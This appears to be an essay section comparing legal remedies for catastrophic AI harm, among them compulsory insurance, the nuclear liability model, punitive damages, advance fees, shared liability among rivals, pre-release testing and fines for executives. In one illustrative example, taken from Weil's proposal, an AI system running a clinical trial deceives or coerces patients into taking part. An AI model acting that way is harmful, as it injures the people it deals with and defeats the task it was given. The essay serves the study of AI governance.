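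When insurers cannot observe how much care people take, insurance can make people less careful, even those whom an accident would bankrupt anyway. Suppose someone with $50,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, and spending $2,490 on care would cut the chance from 15% to 10%. Because the person can lose only $50,000, care saves them $2,500 on average, slightly more than it costs. If an insurance premium takes more than $200 of the $50,000, care saves them less than $2,490 on average, so they stop taking it. An asset requirement avoids this problem.

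The $8 billion firm would recover the cost of the delay once its assets and insurance together reached $24 billion. The law would have to require $16 billion of insurance, far more than the $300 million or so that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. The premium, ignoring the insurer's expenses, would be $160 million without the tests and $80 million with them. The requirement works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has run the tests.

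The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it may shut out people who cannot afford the premium. Shavell considers this less serious for firms, which may be able to borrow against their future profits. The bigger difficulty for AI is that nobody sells the $92 billion of cover the firm would need to pay for the whole catastrophe.

Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the analysis for accidents in which people control the size of the harm instead of its probability. They found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be best. Their analysis fits the earlier example of the firm that would not buy a containment system. Applied strictly to AI, such a rule would ban every frontier developer, since none could pay for $10 trillion of harm.

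### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they could not buy enough insurance to cover a major accident. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, according to Kierans and colleagues, caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of payment, in which insurers cover about the first $500 million, nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. The paper credits this system with persuading insurers to enter the market and reports that the government has made a modest profit from it.

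That profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because the United States has not had an accident on the scale of Fukushima. The first two layers would have paid about 14% of the $97 billion that the Tokyo District Court awarded. European cover is smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

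In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the nuclear model to events in which an AI system causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only party victims could sue. Trout argues that the cap need not weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, because the developer's assets already limit what it can pay. A legal cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than there is now. Without any cap, premiums would be too high for developers to afford.

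Trout also claims that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would add little care and would mainly lead developers to train or release fewer models. Trout offers the figure as an illustration and does not derive it from a model. The claim's truth depends on how quickly additional precautions stop reducing risk. In the earlier numerical version of Shavell's model, making the harm ten times larger raises the optimal spending on care from $2.3 million to $4.6 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%. If AI safety research works like that, liability above $200 billion would still be useful. If developers run out of effective precautions, Trout is right, but training or releasing fewer models may be the right response when a model is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safer.

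The nuclear industry also shows how insurance can hold individuals to account before an accident. Operators who belong to its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute shared its unheeded warnings with a utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer without anyone having to prove in court that a meltdown was foreseeable.

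Copying this for AI would be harder, partly because AI accidents are less clearly defined than reactor accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but usually only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that whenever a model causes a smaller harm, courts use these damages to charge its developer for a related catastrophe that has not happened.

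In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some fall ill. The patients can sue, and their case shows that the developer misjudged the model's goals when it released it. If releasing the model also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of human survival, or $80 billion if each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million.

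The punitive award to a single plaintiff is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected harm for which no one could ever collect damages in court, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the patients' expected injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they lower that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms. A case of deception would bring a larger award than an ordinary software fault because it is more closely tied to the catastrophe.

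For the $8 billion firm, N is 1% of the $92 billion it could not pay, or $0.92 billion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model first causes a smaller accident with $50 million of harm, so the expected compensable harm is $10 million. If a single plaintiff suffers all of the $50 million and the two E terms are equal, the award is five times N, or $4.6 billion. The firm can pay this, and because it has a 20% chance of owing the award, it pays $0.92 billion on average. That equals the expected harm it would otherwise not have been charged for.

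Delaying the release halves N and therefore halves the award. This saves the firm $460 million on average, on top of the $40 million it already stood to save. The delay is then worth $500 million to the firm, the same as to society, so the firm delays. If the catastrophe would cost only $10 billion, the delay would be worth $50 million to both, and the firm would rightly release the model without delay.

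This result depends on how courts read the formula. Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, which in the example would be $50 million. That reading would reduce the award to $0.92 billion. Since the firm would pay it only 20% of the time, it would be charged for a fifth of the risk.

The rule also works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one is 10%, the award has to be $9.2 billion, which is more than the firm owns. The firm would still delay, because a delay would cut the award to $4.6 billion. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the chance of a smaller accident is 20%, the award is $49.6 billion without the delay and $24.8 billion with it. Either award would bankrupt the firm, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller one and releases the model without delay. Smaller accidents would have to happen about 63% of the time for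 the delay to be worthwhile for the firm.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections to this use of punitive damages. Courts have never tried it, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller harms clearly related to the catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

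Weil has a partial answer to the problem of estimation. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators could test whether the model could take it and how likely it would be to do so. The total expected harm from every route would be a minimum value for N. Jurors would have to ignore the accident in the case when judging the risk, because the developer did not know about it at the time of release. Even so, two honest experts could easily disagree about N by a factor of ten, and the award would change by the same factor.

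A developer also cannot avoid the charge just by making smaller accidents rarer, because rarer accidents bring larger awards. It does avoid the charge if it hides the smaller accidents, or if it eliminates them entirely without making the catastrophe less likely.

### A compulsory fee to the government

Trout would instead charge every large developer in advance. Anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the losses from a disaster. Trout argues that governments already carry this risk without being paid for it, because they cannot credibly refuse to help disaster victims or to rescue a vital industry.

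The fee should depend on the risk. Price-Anderson's indemnity fees did not, because officials calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. In Trout's scheme, a government agency estimates how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, estimates how likely each one is.

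Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the survey uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 15% of the group to put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and 30% actually do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others expect, so each can usually do best by answering honestly, provided that most others do too. To keep most respondents honest, Trout would choose mostly independent experts, ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

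If the survey estimates the risk correctly and the fee covers the whole expected harm, the $8 billion firm would owe $1 billion for releasing the model now and $500 million for releasing it after the delay, so it would delay. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee without the tests would be $10 billion. The firm could not pay that, so it could not release the model untested. A fee due in advance therefore acts as a ban when the firm cannot afford it, whereas punitive damages fail in that case.

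However, a fee for each training run cannot affect this decision, because the firm has already trained its model by then. The government would need to charge a second fee at release and make it lower for tested models. A fee based only on computing power would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees.

The other weakness is that the surveyed experts could be wrong. If they thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% when it was really 1%, the delay would save the firm only about $50 million in fees, so it would release the model. Trout says the method needs more testing. The survey cannot produce knowledge that nobody has, but it has an advantage over a jury's estimate because it can draw on developers' private knowledge without making them reveal their secrets.

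Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favors projects funded by several developers. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave the full $4 million, the government would add nothing. This would help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone.

### Making rivals pay the rest

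*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Price-Anderson's second layer works similarly, but with a cap. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Sharing liability would give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law.

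Friedman argues that making rivals pay for the harm a responsible developer cannot cover would not add to moral hazard, which is the obvious objection. The developer would have to use up its own assets first, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. Victims already bear this excess harm, and rivals are in a much better position to do something about it.

That reply is convincing, but it also means that the rule gives the $8 billion firm no new reason to delay, so any change has to come from its rivals. If four of them would split the remaining $92 billion equally, the delay would save each of them $115 million on average. That is less than the $120 million cost of the delay, so none would pay for it alone, but together they would save $460 million and could afford to pay the firm to wait. They could also refuse to share safety tools with it or push for an audit.

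Developers would need to know about the danger to do any of this, but they guard their secrets from competitors. A developer might also exaggerate a rival's risks to slow it down. The suggested formula is weak too, because computing power and revenue measure a developer's size and are poor measures of how careful it is. Friedman acknowledges that the rule also does nothing if courts rarely find developers liable.

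A very large disaster could cost more than the whole industry can pay. It might also lead governments to restrict every developer's models, leaving rivals with less money when they had to pay. The City of Glasgow Bank's failure showed how shared liability can ruin healthy firms. Friedman worries about the opposite case, in which the developer that caused the disaster is close to an important safety breakthrough and should survive. A lower threshold could then bring in the rivals' money earlier, perhaps as a loan.

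### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that compulsory testing can offset much of the harm caused by limited liability. In their model, a developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be, may test it on a few users, and then decides whether to release it to everyone. The developer never pays more in damages than it earns from sales.

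Suppose an algorithm would bring in $1 billion and has a 20% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected net loss to society is $1 billion. Releasing it untested is still profitable on average for the developer, which keeps the $1 billion 80% of the time and loses it to damages otherwise. If a test first reveals that the algorithm is harmful, the developer knows that damages would take everything it earned, so it has nothing to gain from release. Liability for even a small part of the harm is therefore enough to remove the incentive to release an algorithm known to be harmful.

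Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory testing combined with capped liability comes close to the best possible outcome when tests are cheap. Requiring a regulator's approval without liability does not, because developers would still create algorithms that are too risky.

The result makes the generous assumption that a test on a tiny number of users reveals the harm completely. Tests might do this for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but are unlikely to for a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand releases. In the release-or-delay example, testing lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, so the firm still faces the same kind of gamble.

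The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption and reaches a different conclusion. It allows tests to leave some uncertainty and developers to be more optimistic than the regulator. Liability then fails even if developers can pay. A developer who puts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at 0.01% expects to owe only $10 million, and will not spend $120 million to avoid it. In the new model, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the first release to a small group, then approve or withdraw the algorithm based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos model only to selected users at first.

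Fees charged in advance work less well in this model. They can lead to the right final decision about release but not the right amount of testing beforehand, because the ideal fee depends on what each developer privately believes. If a release cannot be reversed, limited testing of this kind is impossible, and the regulator can only permit or forbid the release. Publishing an AI model's parameters is nearly irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

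Guerreiro and colleagues reach a favorable view of regulators partly because they judge every outcome by the regulator's own beliefs. A real regulator may know less than the developer, or may be influenced by the industry, a risk the paper mentions but does not model.

### Comparison with personal liability

The table compares the remedies on four points. The first row assumes an ordinary rule under which executives pay damages after a catastrophe.

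| Remedy | Does the charge arrive before the catastrophe? | Does it grow with the harm? | Who must estimate the risk? | Are victims of the catastrophe paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | No | Only up to the executive's wealth | The executive | Barely |
| Minimum assets (Shavell) | Yes, as a condition of entry | No | The legislature | Up to the developer's assets |
| Compulsory insurance (Shavell) | Yes | Up to the policy limit | The insurer | Up to the assets and the policy limit |
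| Punitive damages (Weil) | Only if a smaller case comes first | Up to the developer's assets | Courts | No more than now, and perhaps less |
| Government fee (Trout) | Yes | Yes | Surveyed experts | As far as the state can pay |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | No | Up to the industry's assets | Rival developers | Up to the industry's assets |
| Testing and approval (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Yes, as a limit on release | Yes | The regulator | Only if liability is added |

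Personal liability does badly on three of the four points, but it does not require an official estimate of the risk. The cautious executive in the release-or-delay example delays without anyone calculating a premium or surveying experts. But that executive would also delay if the possible catastrophe were much smaller. Only remedies based on a numerical estimate of the risk can treat the two cases differently, and how well they do so depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

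Punitive damages can leave the victims of a catastrophe worse off. The $4.6 billion goes to the people hurt in the smaller accident, so the firm would have only $3.4 billion left if the catastrophe came later. After a $10 trillion disaster, perhaps only a government that could still borrow or tax on that scale could pay everyone. Trout notes that governments are judgement-proof too when the harm is extinction.

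### Personal penalties that support the other remedies

Most of these remedies depend on information that only the developer has. An insurer needs to know whether the developer ran the tests, a regulator needs the results, and a court cannot award punitive damages for a smaller accident that nobody reported. Personal penalties are much better suited to making people disclose this information truthfully than to paying for a catastrophe.

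Suppose the chief executive in the example could falsely certify that the firm had run its tests, so that it could release the model at once and save the $120 million cost of the delay. The executive, who owns 1% of the shares, would gain about $0.8 million on average, after subtracting the expected loss from the higher risk of losing those shares. If investigators catch one false certificate in five, a fine of $5 million would outweigh that gain, and the executive could pay it from $20 million of other property. The same fine would work whether the potential catastrophe was $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it only has to outweigh the gain from lying. A court could also impose it before any catastrophe, using the firm's own records.

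Fining executives personally would also help punitive damages work if executives had a personal duty to report smaller accidents, and would help shared liability work if they had a personal duty to answer rivals' auditors honestly. The law would have to bar the company and its insurer from paying the fine, as it does when British bankers are fined.

If victims could sue only the developer, as Trout proposes, they would lose their existing right to sue an executive who took part in the wrong. They would probably gain more from compulsory insurance than they lost, since executives could pay so little. But the law would have to make clear that regulators and prosecutors could still punish individuals.

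Penalties for lying also do not stop an executive who believes a dangerous model is safe and reports every result accurately. Stopping that executive requires an insurer or regulator that can refuse coverage or approval.
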